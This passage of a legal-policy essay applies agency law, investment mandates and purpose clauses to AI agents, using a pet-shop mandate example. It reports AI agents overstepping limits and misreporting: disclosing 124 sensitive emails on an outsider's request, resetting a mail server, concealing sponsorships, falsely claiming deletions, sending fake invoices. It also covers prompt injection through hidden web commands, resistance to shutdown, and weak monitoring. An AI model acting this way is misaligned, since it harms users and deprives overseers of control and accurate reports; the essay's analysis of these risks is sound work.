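Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation rather than agency, because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have had a defence, although Rivers did not explain how much testing would be enough. Under article 7 of the UNCITRAL model, by contrast, whether an action counts as the deployer's does not depend on how careful the deployer was.

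Agency law does apply when the supposed agent is a company. In July 2024, a federal court in California considered software that employers use to screen job applicants. As Blycha and colleagues note, the court in that case, *Mobley v. Workday*, allowed a claim that the software's vendor had acted as the employers' agent. This fits the Restatement because a vendor is a legal person, so it can owe duties and pay damages even though its software cannot.

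Developers also face claims over how they test their models. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, claiming that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case concerns danger to the public and OpenAI's statements about safety, so it may be of little help in deciding who pays for an unwanted supply contract.

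### "Make $1 million"

These rules mostly determine who is responsible after an AI agent has acted. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is more interested in what an AI agent should do with an open-ended instruction. In his main example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not specify which website to use, what to sell, which customers to approach or how to advertise, so the AI agent has to choose. The user would hate many of the profitable choices.

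A human agent would have to read this instruction reasonably and might have to ask what the user meant. Drawing on computer science, Kolt doubts that software will do the same by default, because an AI agent pursues the goal it has been given and may ignore anything the goal leaves out. Profit is easier to measure than fair treatment of customers, so the AI agent may reach the target by misleading them. As one remedy, Kolt discusses training AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, which would make them more likely to ask.

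Kolt then examines how principals usually control human agents, starting with *incentives*. A shop owner can pay the manager a share of the profits, but money does not motivate software. Developers could perhaps build an AI agent that valued its own wealth, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve. Kolt also thinks many failures will come from incompetence, which a bonus would not fix.

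Monitoring AI agents is difficult because they can act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. Their decisions may also be hard to judge, as when an agent running a shop cuts prices to attract customers. Asking people to check systems meant to outperform them is somewhat self-defeating. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways, and users who trust the checks may become careless.

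A principal can enforce an agent's duties by dismissing the agent, suing for losses or damaging the agent's reputation. Shutting down an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and some systems may resist being shut down. Fines, prison and disgrace don't deter software unless someone has designed it to avoid them. Designing it to value its own freedom would also give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

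Kolt's argument about incentives is convincing for the AI agent itself, but the companies that build and deploy it are motivated by money. A developer that had to refund every unauthorised purchase would have a good reason to prevent them. Kolt still supports enforcement against people and companies who can respond to it, and he makes liability one of the three principles of his proposal.

### Limits built into the software

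Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic. Desai teaches law and Riedl teaches computing, both at Georgia Tech. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look for engineering that prevents each one. They think it is a mistake to apply the law's rules for human agents directly to software.

Their first answer is the *application programming interface*, or API, which is the set of requests one program will accept from another. An AI agent that wants to buy something online usually has to send a request to the seller's server, which can refuse it. Suppose the office supplier's system accepts orders of up to £500 from this account. An order for the £6,000 coffee machine would fail however the AI agent had read its instructions, whereas a secret limit on a shop manager doesn't stop the manager from making the purchase.

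However, someone has to think of the right limit first. A £500 cap on each payment would not stop the AI agent from signing a two-year contract at £200 a month. Some AI agents also use ordinary websites by typing and clicking, as Kolt notes of OpenAI's Operator. A seller's server may be unable to distinguish such an agent from its user, and would then accept any order the user could place.

Their second answer is *value alignment*, training a model to act in line with human values. Developers usually train for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In their earlier paper, Riedl and Desai argued that these aims leave out loyalty. They imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, and the user may never learn about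 the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

They want developers to make loyalty one of the aims of training. They also want AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for, so that outsiders can decide whether to deal with that person and know whom to hold responsible. Both proposals are sensible, but the company with the hidden deal may also be the one that decides what the AI agent learns, and training for loyalty would cost that company money.

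Desai and Riedl answer Kolt directly on monitoring, arguing that software could be easier to monitor than a person. They are right about recording what happened, because a program can log every order it places. But Kolt's concern was partly about judging decisions, and no one can tell from a complete log of price cuts whether they were wise.

Neither paper assumes that AI agents will avoid ordinary mistakes. Desai and Riedl cite a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let an AI agent run a small shop in its office. The agent sold some items at a loss after people talked it into doing so, and it turned down an offer that would have made a large profit. Desai and Riedl also mention a business owner whose software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent further errors, which is roughly how a careful employer would handle a clerk's mistakes.

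They hope better explanations from AI agents will help users reverse mistakes and sometimes prevent them. But a model's account of its own reasoning can be inaccurate. A plain statement of what the AI agent is about to buy, and for how much, would probably be more useful because the user can check it.

### The case against the analogy

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the comparison with human agents fails earlier, because it is unclear who the principal is. One company trains the model, another may host it, and a third adds its own instructions and tools before the user types a request. All of them shape what the AI agent does, and the user cannot see most of the companies' choices. Human agents have employers and regulators too, but nobody can rewrite how a human agent thinks.

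An outsider may also influence an AI agent by hiding a command on a web page, because the agent reads the page and its user's instructions as much the same kind of text. Cheong and colleagues describe a set of tests in which an AI agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than its owner told it the request was urgent. Unlike an employee bribed to disclose the emails, the AI agent had nothing to gain.

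One paper finds that AI agents fall short on four duties that a human agent owes: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. On loyalty, it cites a study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. On disclosure, an AI agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, although they were still in its current session. On care, another reset an entire mail server to delete one email. On obedience, AI agents often miss instructions when they have many to follow, and sometimes carry out harmful ones that they should refuse.

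Cheong and colleagues' argument about incentives and divided loyalty is stronger than their list of AI agents' errors. They acknowledge that their findings about competence may soon be out of date. But an AI agent that never misread an instruction would still have no money, career or freedom to lose, and it could still favour its developer's business partners.

They are less convincing about *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. They object that courts decide what counts as work partly by considering human failings that software lacks, such as drunkenness and personal motives. But a court could ask whether the AI agent was doing the job its deployer had given it. That question might be easier to answer for an AI agent than for a human employee, because there would be no private motives to consider.

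*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission that appears to be an earlier version of the paper, warns that the analogy "invites misplaced reliance". People who hear the word "agent" may assume that the software has a legal duty to put them first. Cheong and colleagues infer this mainly from the word's associations and from how companies market their products, so it is plausible but unproven. They recommend that developers tell users plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary. Financial firms already disclose whether they are fiduciaries or brokers. A similar notice for AI agents would cost little, but many users would probably not read it.

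Cheong and colleagues name Kolt, as well as Desai and Riedl, among the writers who use agency law to govern AI, but they disagree with these writers less than this suggests. Kolt devotes a third of his argument to the limits of agency law, and Desai and Riedl reject applying it directly. All of them want new technical tools. The main difference, on which both sides can be right, is that Kolt, Desai and Riedl still find the law useful for spotting problems, while Cheong and colleagues think its vocabulary misleads people about who is looking after them.

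### What works without a person in the agent's place

Attribution works well without a human agent, because it requires only an action and someone who used the AI agent to take it. It is in some ways simpler than with a human agent, because the deployer cannot claim that the AI agent was acting for itself. When several companies have shaped the AI agent, the outsider can usually hold the deployer to the contract and leave the companies to divide the loss among themselves.

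Apparent authority also still protects outsiders who deal with an AI agent, since it does not depend on what the agent believed. The American Law Institute defines it as a power of "an agent or other actor", which makes it a little easier to extend beyond agents in the strict sense. A supplier that has received five months of paid orders can rely on that history whether a person or a program placed the orders.

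Outsiders do lose some guidance when the agent is an AI. A wholesaler can guess what a grocery manager may buy because the trade's customs are long established. Nobody yet knows what an AI purchasing agent may usually do, so sellers will find it harder to tell which of its orders should arouse suspicion. An outsider who doesn't know who is behind an AI agent is also worse off than Watteau, who could have sued Humble personally for the cigars. A seller cannot sue software, so it must find the deployer.

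The rules for interpreting instructions need more adaptation because they depend on what the agent reasonably believed, and it is debatable whether an AI agent believes anything. A court could instead ask how a reasonable person would have read the same instruction in the same circumstances. The answer helps to decide whether a human agent must compensate the principal, but with an AI agent it could help to show whether the deployer gave a careless instruction or the developer sold a product that misreads clear ones.

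The duty of loyalty does not apply to AI agents in its usual form. Developers can train an AI agent to put its user first, but if the agent is disloyal, the user cannot recover damages from it or make it hand over a secret profit. The threat of having to pay does much to keep human agents loyal when nobody is watching.

A company could take on that duty in the software's place. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a literary agency called LitAI that uses AI agents to pitch authors' books to publishers. It rejects treating the software as LitAI's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author. LitAI is therefore the author's agent and is fully responsible for what its software does. If the software favoured a publisher that paid LitAI a commission, the author could sue LitAI.

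Many users will not have such a clear claim. Someone who subscribes to a general-purpose AI agent has not hired a literary agency, and the provider may argue that it only supplied a tool. The provider's terms of service may also cap its liability or require arbitration. New European Union product liability rules make it easier to claim for defective software, but they mainly cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help an office whose agent bought too much toner.

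## One AI mandate written on three legal models

The office with too much toner might have avoided the problem by giving its AI agent a better instruction. Agency law, investment mandates and purpose clauses each suggest a way to write one. To compare them, suppose the owner of a small pet shop connects an AI agent to the shop's email, sales records, supplier accounts and payment card, and tells it to "keep the shop stocked and profitable". The shop sells about 100 bags of dog food a month, buying them at £20 a bag and selling them at £30. It has £4,000 of stock at current wholesale prices, including £1,000 of dog food.

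### Three ways to write it

The *agency version* appoints the AI agent for a stated series of purchases and reserves some acts for the owner:

> Until 31 December, reorder dog food, cat food, litter, bedding and toys as they run low. You may agree prices and delivery dates. Get my written approval before you buy any other kind of goods, borrow money, sign a contract lasting more than three months, or give any of this work to another person or AI agent.

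The reserved acts need express approval, as certain acts do under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. The AI agent has to read the rest of the mandate as a reasonable person would.

The *investment version* looks more like a fund's guidelines:

- **Objective:** keep regular products in stock at least nine days in ten, and earn a gross profit of at least 25 per cent of sales each quarter.
- **Suppliers and goods:** the shop's three usual wholesalers, and the same five kinds of goods.
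- **Limits:** £2,500 an order, £6,000 a month, no product above 30 per cent of the stock's value, and no price more than 20 per cent above the last one paid.
- **Price changes:** if a price change alone takes existing stock over a limit, this is not a breach. Tell the owner the same day and buy no more of that product until the owner replies.
- **Borrowing and delegation:** no borrowing except on the wholesalers' usual 30-day invoices, and no use of another company's AI agent without written consent.
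- **Reports:** a weekly list of purchases, sales and refused offers, and same-day notice of any breach. The owner's silence about a report is not approval.
- **Ending:** the owner can end the mandate at any time. The AI agent then stops ordering and lists any orders still open.

The rule about silence adapts a clause in the Investment Association's model, under which a party does not lose a right by delaying its use. Without this rule, an AI agent might treat months of unanswered reports as permission, as Grace claimed to have done with the fur workers' trustees.

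The *purpose version* is one sentence: "This AI agent exists to keep the shop stocked and profitable." It is almost what the owner first wrote, and people running real experiments have written similar instructions. In Anthropic's office shop experiment, *Project Vend* (2025), researchers told the AI model Claude to make profits by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the startup Andon Labs told an AI agent to run a profitable café in Stockholm, be friendly and work out the operational details itself.

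A company's purpose clause once limited its legal capacity. The purpose version of the AI mandate has no such effect, because an owner's instruction to software does not change what the owner can legally do. A purchase outside the purpose is therefore not void, but more like an order placed by a shop manager who has ignored private instructions.

### Four events

Suppose the wholesale price of dog food doubles to £40 a bag. One of the usual wholesalers offers 150 fish tanks, which the shop has never sold, for £1,200. A lender offers the shop a £10,000 loan to buy extra stock at a discount. Finally, another company's AI agent offers to take over the negotiations with suppliers.

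The table assumes that the limits exist only as written instructions and that outsiders do not know about them. The loss column covers cases in which the AI agent makes a deal, with or without permission, that turns out badly. The last column assumes that the agent asks and reports as instructed.

| Event | Version | May the AI agent go ahead? | Who bears the loss? | When does the owner find out? |
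|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog food doubles in price | Agency | Probably not without asking | Owner | When the AI agent asks |
| | Investment | No, the price is over the limit | Owner, perhaps with a claim against the provider | The same day |
| | Purpose | Unclear | Owner | From the invoice or the accounts |
| Cheap fish tanks | Agency | Only with approval | Owner, perhaps with a claim against the provider | Before any purchase |
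| | Investment | No, tanks are not on the list | Owner, perhaps with a claim against the provider | In the weekly report |
| | Purpose | Yes | Owner | When the tanks arrive |
| £10,000 loan | Agency | Only with approval | Owner, or the lender if it should have checked | Before any loan |
| | Investment | No | Owner, or the lender if it should have checked | In the weekly report |
| | Purpose | Doubtful | Owner, or the lender if it should have checked | Perhaps at the first repayment |
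| Another company's AI agent | Agency | Only with approval | Owner, perhaps with a claim against a provider | Before it starts work |
| | Investment | Only with written consent | Owner, perhaps with a claim against a provider | Before it starts work |
| | Purpose | Probably | Owner | Perhaps never |

The owner appears in every row of the loss column because the law generally attributes an AI agent's actions, not just its purchases, to its deployer. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI agent running a San Francisco shop had hired two workers, but their formal employer was Andon Labs, the company behind the shop.

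The mandate's wording affects the owner's chance of recovering the money from the AI agent's provider. The owner can more easily argue that the software is defective if it bought fish tanks despite a clear ban than if it misjudged what would be profitable. Even with a clear ban, a pet shop probably has to accept any liability cap in the provider's standard terms, whereas a pension fund can negotiate with its manager.

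### When dog food doubles in price

After the price rise, the owner's two aims conflict. Buying another 100 bags would keep the shelves full, but if the shop still charges £30, it loses £10 on each bag and £1,000 over the month. If the shop runs out of dog food, customers who came for it may do the rest of their shopping elsewhere too.

The agency version lets the AI agent agree prices, so its wording covers the purchase. But a reasonable person who saw a regular product double in price would probably ask the owner first. The purpose version gives the AI agent an argument for either choice, so the owner could hardly say afterwards that the agent had broken the mandate.

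The investment version stops the purchase only because it limits the price as well as the size of an order. With the £2,500 limit alone, the AI agent could have bought 62 bags at £40.

The rise also takes dog food from 25 to 40 per cent of the stock's value without any new purchase. The rule on price changes excuses this, as the Investment Association's model would for a fund. But the comparison with a fund is weak here, because an investor with too much of one asset worries that its price will fall, whereas a shopkeeper can sell the dog food within a fortnight and then needs more. If the owner is on holiday and does not reply, the rule leaves the shop with an empty shelf, and the owner also bears that loss, though it won't appear on any invoice.

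### Fish tanks, gloves and onions

The fish tanks meet every numerical limit in the investment version. They cost less than £2,500 and would make up 23 per cent of the stock at cost. Only the list of goods rules them out. The pet shop lists what the AI agent can buy, which excludes anything new. The labourers' pension trustees instead listed what their manager could not buy, so a new kind of security was allowed. The pet shop's approach can lose it money, since it would have made £1,800 if it could have sold all the tanks for £20 each.

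If the AI agent buys the tanks anyway, the owner probably has to pay, because the wholesaler can rely on months of paid orders and pet shops often sell fish tanks. The purpose version would allow the purchase, and arguably also a cheap load of garden furniture, since that could be profitable too.

The Stockholm café shows what such freedom can lead to. Its AI agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that none of the café's dishes used. An Andon Labs employee told reporters that the agent forgot old orders once they dropped out of its working memory. Whatever the reason for the mistake, a list of permitted goods would have ruled out the tomatoes, and a quantity limit would have ruled out most of the gloves. In a later phase of Anthropic's own shop experiment, staff had to step in over a bulk onion contract that American law forbids.

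### Borrowing and handing work on

The loan would run for six months at 12 per cent a year, so the interest would be £600. If the AI agent expects to make £1,500 on the extra stock, borrowing should raise profit by £900. But if the stock sells for half what it cost, the shop loses £5,600.

The purpose version does not mention borrowing. Borrowing could be defended as a way to make a profit, but English courts do not read a power to borrow into the general words of a power of attorney, and the same caution seems sensible here. A lender would probably want the owner's signature anyway. The more likely danger is that the shop's payment card is a credit card, which lets the AI agent borrow without asking anyone. A mandate that bans borrowing should therefore state whether card balances and supplier invoices count as borrowing.

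If an AI agent with a spending limit of £6,000 a month hands work to a second agent with the same limit, the two can spend £12,000 a month without either exceeding its limit. The owner needs to set one £6,000 budget for both or split that amount between them.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose that permissions narrow each time one AI agent delegates to another. The owner could also cap the number of delegations. A cap of zero forbids delegation, and a cap of one lets a second agent do some of the work but not appoint a third.

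South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, suggest another check, in which the second AI agent replies by stating precisely how it has understood the limits, and either the user or the first AI agent approves that statement. The user's approval is a much better safeguard, because the first AI agent may itself have misread the mandate.

### How well an open purpose works

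Recent experiments give some reason to avoid the purpose version. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven AI agents that each received $300, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible", and earned nothing in three days. One sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers immediately voided them. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. All 15 businesses listed were losing money, between $18 and $503 each.

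Neither experiment compared agents with and without a detailed mandate, so the results do not show how much one would have helped. Anthropic's shop, which did better in its later phase, offers a rough comparison. The Decoder reported that Anthropic mainly credited the improvement to better tools and compulsory procedures, such as researching prices before quoting them, rather than to the AI "CEO" it had added as a supervisor. But Anthropic changed several things at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

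The fake invoices also show a gap in the investment version. All its limits in pounds apply to money going out, and an invoice costs nothing to send. The agency version handles this better because it permits only buying. An owner could sensibly combine the two, taking the lists of permitted and reserved acts from the agency version and the numbers and reports from the investment version. A statement of purpose is still worth adding because it helps the AI agent make choices that neither list covers.

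### Stopping a purchase or dividing the loss

If a human manager buys forbidden fish tanks, the law mostly decides afterwards who bears the loss. With an AI agent, the owner can often make the purchase impossible by having the bank refuse card payments above £2,500 and the wholesaler limit the shop's account to five kinds of goods.

Human delegation also relies partly on prevention. Employers put limits on staff cards, and fund managers use software to check trades in advance. But prevention matters more with an AI agent because the agent cannot compensate anyone.

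South and colleagues think that written instructions to an AI agent are too unreliable to be the only safeguard. Someone could trick the agent, or it could misread its instructions. A limit at the bank would work in either case. They recommend basing the main limits on resources, such as accounts, files and websites, because ordinary software can check a list of these but can't check whether an order is profitable.

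To make this easier for users, South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate plain instructions into precise rules, which the user reviews before they take effect. The pet shop's owner might write "pet food" and receive a list of 200 product codes. The owner could easily miss that the list includes horse feed or leaves out the special cat food that a regular customer buys. South and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also warn that people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them, so asking the owner about every doubtful product is not a good solution either.

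A technical limit also has to be set exactly, before anyone knows what will happen. Legal limits can be vaguer, because a court can decide later what was reasonable. Suppose the shop needs £2,600 of food before a long holiday weekend. A good manager might exceed the £2,500 limit, and the owner would probably approve the purchase afterwards, but the bank would refuse the payment. An AI agent could also get around the limit by splitting a £4,000 order into two, so the owner would need a monthly limit at the bank as well.

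Technical limits are therefore most useful for acts that could do serious damage and the shop rarely needs, such as borrowing. For ordinary restocking, a generous limit and a quick report may cost the owner less than constant refusals. Ibrahim and Li accept that preventing every misuse is impractical, and want systems to record who authorised each action so that people can investigate afterwards.

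### Limits that suppliers can see

A wholesaler cannot learn what the owner has forbidden from an instruction given only to the AI agent. South and colleagues propose attaching a digital document to the AI agent's requests. A seller could use the document to confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what the agent may do.

This could change who pays for the fish tanks, because a wholesaler that has read "pet food, litter, bedding and toys only" cannot reasonably believe that the AI agent has authority to buy them. It would probably bear the loss if it delivered the tanks instead of refusing the order. A document sent with each order also reaches suppliers the owner has never heard of, which a letter to the shop's regular suppliers would not.

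Visible limits would also help when the owner withdraws permission. In Ibrahim and Li's system, software checks whether the permission still exists each time an AI agent tries to use it. If the café's baker had used such software, the software would have rejected the bread order the assistant placed after the owner withdrew permission.

All this depends on sellers checking the limits. South and colleagues recognise that a limit could be ineffective if an outside company fails to enforce it, and a wholesaler with 150 unwanted fish tanks has little reason to look for a ban. It would have more reason if courts treated the attached document as notice of the limits, but that could be harsh on a small seller whose system cannot read it. Both papers mainly offer designs. Ibrahim and Li measured their system's speed on large artificial sets of permissions, which does not show whether real sellers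 would use it.

The owner may also want to keep some limits private. A wholesaler that knows the AI agent can pay up to 20 per cent more than last time may raise its price by that much. South and colleagues describe credentials that reveal only the facts a particular deal requires, so the shop could disclose the list of goods and hide the price limit. But the seller would not know about a hidden limit, so the owner would still have to pay if the AI agent exceeded it. A technical block is a better way to enforce private limits. For instance, the shop's ordering software could reject any price above the limit.

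## Does the decline of ultra vires predict looser AI mandates?

The pet shop's owner can give the AI agent a narrow mandate but might later loosen it. British companies once had to state their objects, and their lawyers soon wrote objects that covered almost any business. People who use AI agents might likewise start with narrow instructions and end with something close to "do whatever seems profitable".

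### The argument in steps

The argument for this prediction is a reconstruction that joins the history of company purposes to newer claims about AI:

1. The law once held companies to narrow purposes.
2. Identifiable pressures wore those limits away.
3. The same pressures act on the mandates of AI agents.
4. Nothing of comparable strength holds those mandates in place.
5. Therefore the mandates of AI agents will widen.

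The history in the first two steps is sound, but it combines several changes with different causes. Corruption best explains why special charters ended, companies' wish to change business explains why purpose clauses became wide, and unfairness to outsiders explains why courts no longer treat ultra vires contracts as void. A pressure that ended one of these limits may not affect AI mandates.

An AI agent's mandate widens if the agent may take more kinds of action, or larger ones, without asking anyone first. This is similar to how companies widened their own powers, for example when a rubber business gave itself the power to deal in shares. The repeal of ultra vires is not a close parallel, because no statute sets the pet shop's £2,500 limit on an order and no legislature has to remove it.

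A deployer can loosen or tighten an AI agent's mandate just by typing a new instruction. Victorian companies had much less flexibility. The Companies Act 1862 stopped them from changing their objects, so founders had a strong reason to make those objects as wide as possible at the start. A pet shop owner can let an agent deal in five kinds of goods and add fish tanks later, and so has less reason to permit everything at once.

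### Programmers who stopped approving

People who use AI agents want to avoid constant questions, much as companies wanted to be free to change business. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers. In early 2026 its default settings required users to approve each action by hand, according to an Anthropic study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users still let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people who had used it at least 750 times, the figure was over 40 per cent, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki.

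These percentages compare beginners with veterans, so they don't prove that individual users became more relaxed. People who disliked giving an AI agent so much freedom may simply have stopped using it. The veterans also interrupted Claude Code more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step, much as a client who gives a manager discretion reads reports instead of approving trades.

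Later figures from Anthropic, reported in Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, suggest that many users had gone further. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts turned off. By June 2026, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from a command line had written *allow rules*, standing permissions for particular commands. Of those users, 5 per cent had allowed every command. Another 43 per cent had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because such a program can do almost anything its user can.

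The allow rules resemble the all-purpose wording in objects clauses, but users may not have intended them to be so broad. Bell Houses' clause explicitly let its directors add any business they thought advantageous, whereas a programmer might allow all Python programs just to avoid being asked for permission.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team subscribers to *auto mode*, in which a second AI model (a *classifier*) reviews actions in the user's place. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that users had been approving 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most were probably for safe, routine commands, but the company suspected that approval had also become a habit.

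Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). The busiest programmers may have switched first, so auto mode probably caused only part of the increase. Even half that gain would make it hard to persuade a firm to give up auto mode.

People are also giving the software more valuable work. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated the value of the typical task by comparing it with freelance job postings. This estimate rose by about 25 per cent on average between October 2025 and April 2026. A programmer whose allow rules stayed the same over those months could still have been delegating more.

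Programmers therefore want flexibility, as companies do. It is less clear that shops do. Programmers can usually undo a bad change to their code before customers see it, but a shop that buys 150 fish tanks may have to keep them.

### "Built to handle everything"

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a consumer agent that could spend money and send email. It sought permission before any "actions of consequence" (MacRumors, 2025). Isa Fulford, who worked on it, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that the user started every task. She expected future agents to do things without the user having to ask.

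That happened in September 2026, when OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots. Its launch announcement, *Introducing dots*, describes them as "built to handle everything", which is about as wide as the Crown Bank's objects. According to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and check the shop's price-match policy. But it starts a refund request only once the user approves.

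The advertised purpose of a dot is therefore much wider than its permission. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give dots goals, define what the dots can do on their own, and can write custom rules. A separate check runs before a dot acts.

A new dot can access only its own computer, and it asks for more access as its tasks require. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found these requests natural and became comfortable letting the dot do more. This is good design, but it could widen a mandate without anyone deciding how wide it should be. The pet shop's owner might connect the email account in January, the suppliers in February and the payment card in March, each time for a sensible reason. By April the AI agent could do things the owner would have refused to allow on the first day.

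Purchases are still under close control. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a substitute card number, so the dot never receives the real one. In law this looks more like a series of single orders than a discretionary account, if users read what they approve.

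OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. This would loosen the mandate, since the dot could buy without asking. But many people would also have written limits for the first time, resembling the investment version of the pet shop's mandate.

OpenAI's December 2026 update opened Dots to a cheaper subscription and let them sign in to websites through a password manager, but purchases still needed approval. It also added a view in the app where users can monitor, stop or redirect background work (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, Dots became available by default in Enterprise workspaces on 18 November unless an administrator opted out.

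Between July 2025 and December 2026, OpenAI's agents gained the freedom to start tasks and access more accounts, but not to buy things on their own. This only partly fits the prediction that mandates will widen.

### Outsiders, investors and corruption

Unfairness to outsiders was a major reason the law stopped treating ultra vires contracts as void, but it gives little reason to loosen AI mandates. Unlike the merchant who sold coke to the panel factory, a wholesaler who sells fish tanks to the pet shop's AI agent can usually make the owner pay, so the wholesaler has no reason to campaign for wider mandates. The owner bears the loss and therefore has a reason to narrow the mandate.

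Some outsiders would rather not deal with AI agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines said it would block them from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. The broker Schwab and the bank JPMorgan have also blocked them. These bans limit what an AI agent can do, even with its user's permission. OpenAI has responded with a guide to help businesses let its agents through, so some of the bans may not last.

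Corruption has no obvious counterpart either, because nobody needs a politician's permission to tell an AI agent to buy dog food.

The decline in investors' objections is a closer comparison, but it does not clearly favour wider mandates. A shareholder who worries that one company will enter a foolish business can spread the risk by buying shares in many others. The pet shop's owner cannot spread the risk of a reckless AI agent this way, because the shop has one bank account and one reputation with its suppliers. A large firm that runs hundreds of agents on small, separate tasks can spread that risk, so it might reasonably allow each agent more freedom.

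### Competition

Competition between states probably did not start the decline of narrow company purposes, but competition between AI developers is already important. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) presents Dots as a challenge to Muse, Meta's personal agent. Voorhees complained that his dot could connect to only one Mac at a time, and wanted it to join a private network of his devices, as Muses can. He also reports that OpenAI knew Grok Bot's use of several agents was popular and planned to let users have more than one dot. If customers can get wider access from a competitor, a developer has a reason to offer it.

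But the pressure has limits. OpenAI announced Dots less than a day after delaying its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. Dots used the existing GPT-6 Astra model, so the delay did not prevent the launch.

Deployers also compete with each other, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that competition could steadily reduce human influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people to work, decide and take part. As machines become better and cheaper at these things, organisations that keep humans in charge of decisions may be outcompeted by those that don't. Each organisation could have a good reason to give AI a little more control, even if few people wanted the combined result.

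For mandates, this means that a pet shop whose owner checks every order could lose customers to one whose owner doesn't. But competition should remove only checks that cost more than they save. Suppose the owner spends an hour a week approving orders and values that hour at £20. If the checks prevent one £1,000 mistake a year, they save about £19 a week, so dropping them gains almost nothing. If the AI agent improves and would make such a mistake only once in five years, the checks save about £4 a week, and the owner will probably drop them.

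That calculation includes only the shop's own losses. If an AI agent misleads customers, as Kolt fears one might when told to make $1 million, the owner could profit from leaving it unchecked until somebody sues. Competition then favours looser limits even when they do more harm than good. This part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument seems strong, but it does not show how quickly limits would loosen or that regulators could not slow the process.

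Competition between developers for subscribers is a better reason to expect wider AI mandates than the history of ultra vires is. Both arguments lead to a similar conclusion, but if mandates widen because of competition, we would learn little about whether company law was a useful guide.

### Limits that have not eroded

The weakest premise is that nothing holds AI mandates in place. Investment clients still write detailed guidelines for their managers. Cripps argues that these have generally become tighter. Whether or not that is true, managers' discretion has clearly not widened, as company purposes have, to cover "any lawful business".

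This difference probably depends on who writes the limit. A company's founders wrote its purpose clause, and they or the directors they chose wanted room to act. A pension fund's trustees write limits for someone else who will handle the fund's money. A deployer is in much the same position as the trustees because it writes limits for software that will spend the deployer's money, though the software has no lawyer to argue for wider terms.

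But the AI agent's provider does have an interest in wider terms, because it may earn more when people use the agent more. It also chooses the default settings and designs the screens on which users grant access. Most people accept the settings that come with an app, whereas pension trustees can hire a lawyer to change a manager's standard contract.

Public bodies show that strict limits on an organisation's powers can survive when the people harmed by exceeding them cannot easily leave. Using an AI agent does not remove those limits, so a college with no power to enter into a finance lease cannot gain it by telling software to arrange one. Public bodies will therefore have reasons to keep some limits in their AI mandates, whatever private firms do.

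The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust them too readily, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

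These duties would do little for the pet shop, because high-risk uses include sorting job applications and deciding who can get credit, but not ordinary restocking. Most of the duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027. They therefore cannot explain why anyone has so far kept an AI agent's mandate narrow.

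Other European rules may have had more effect on Dots. Ortiz reports that OpenAI launched them later in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland because regulatory approvals took extra time. The delay lasted about two months, and it is unclear whether it changed what a dot may do.

### Cheap limits

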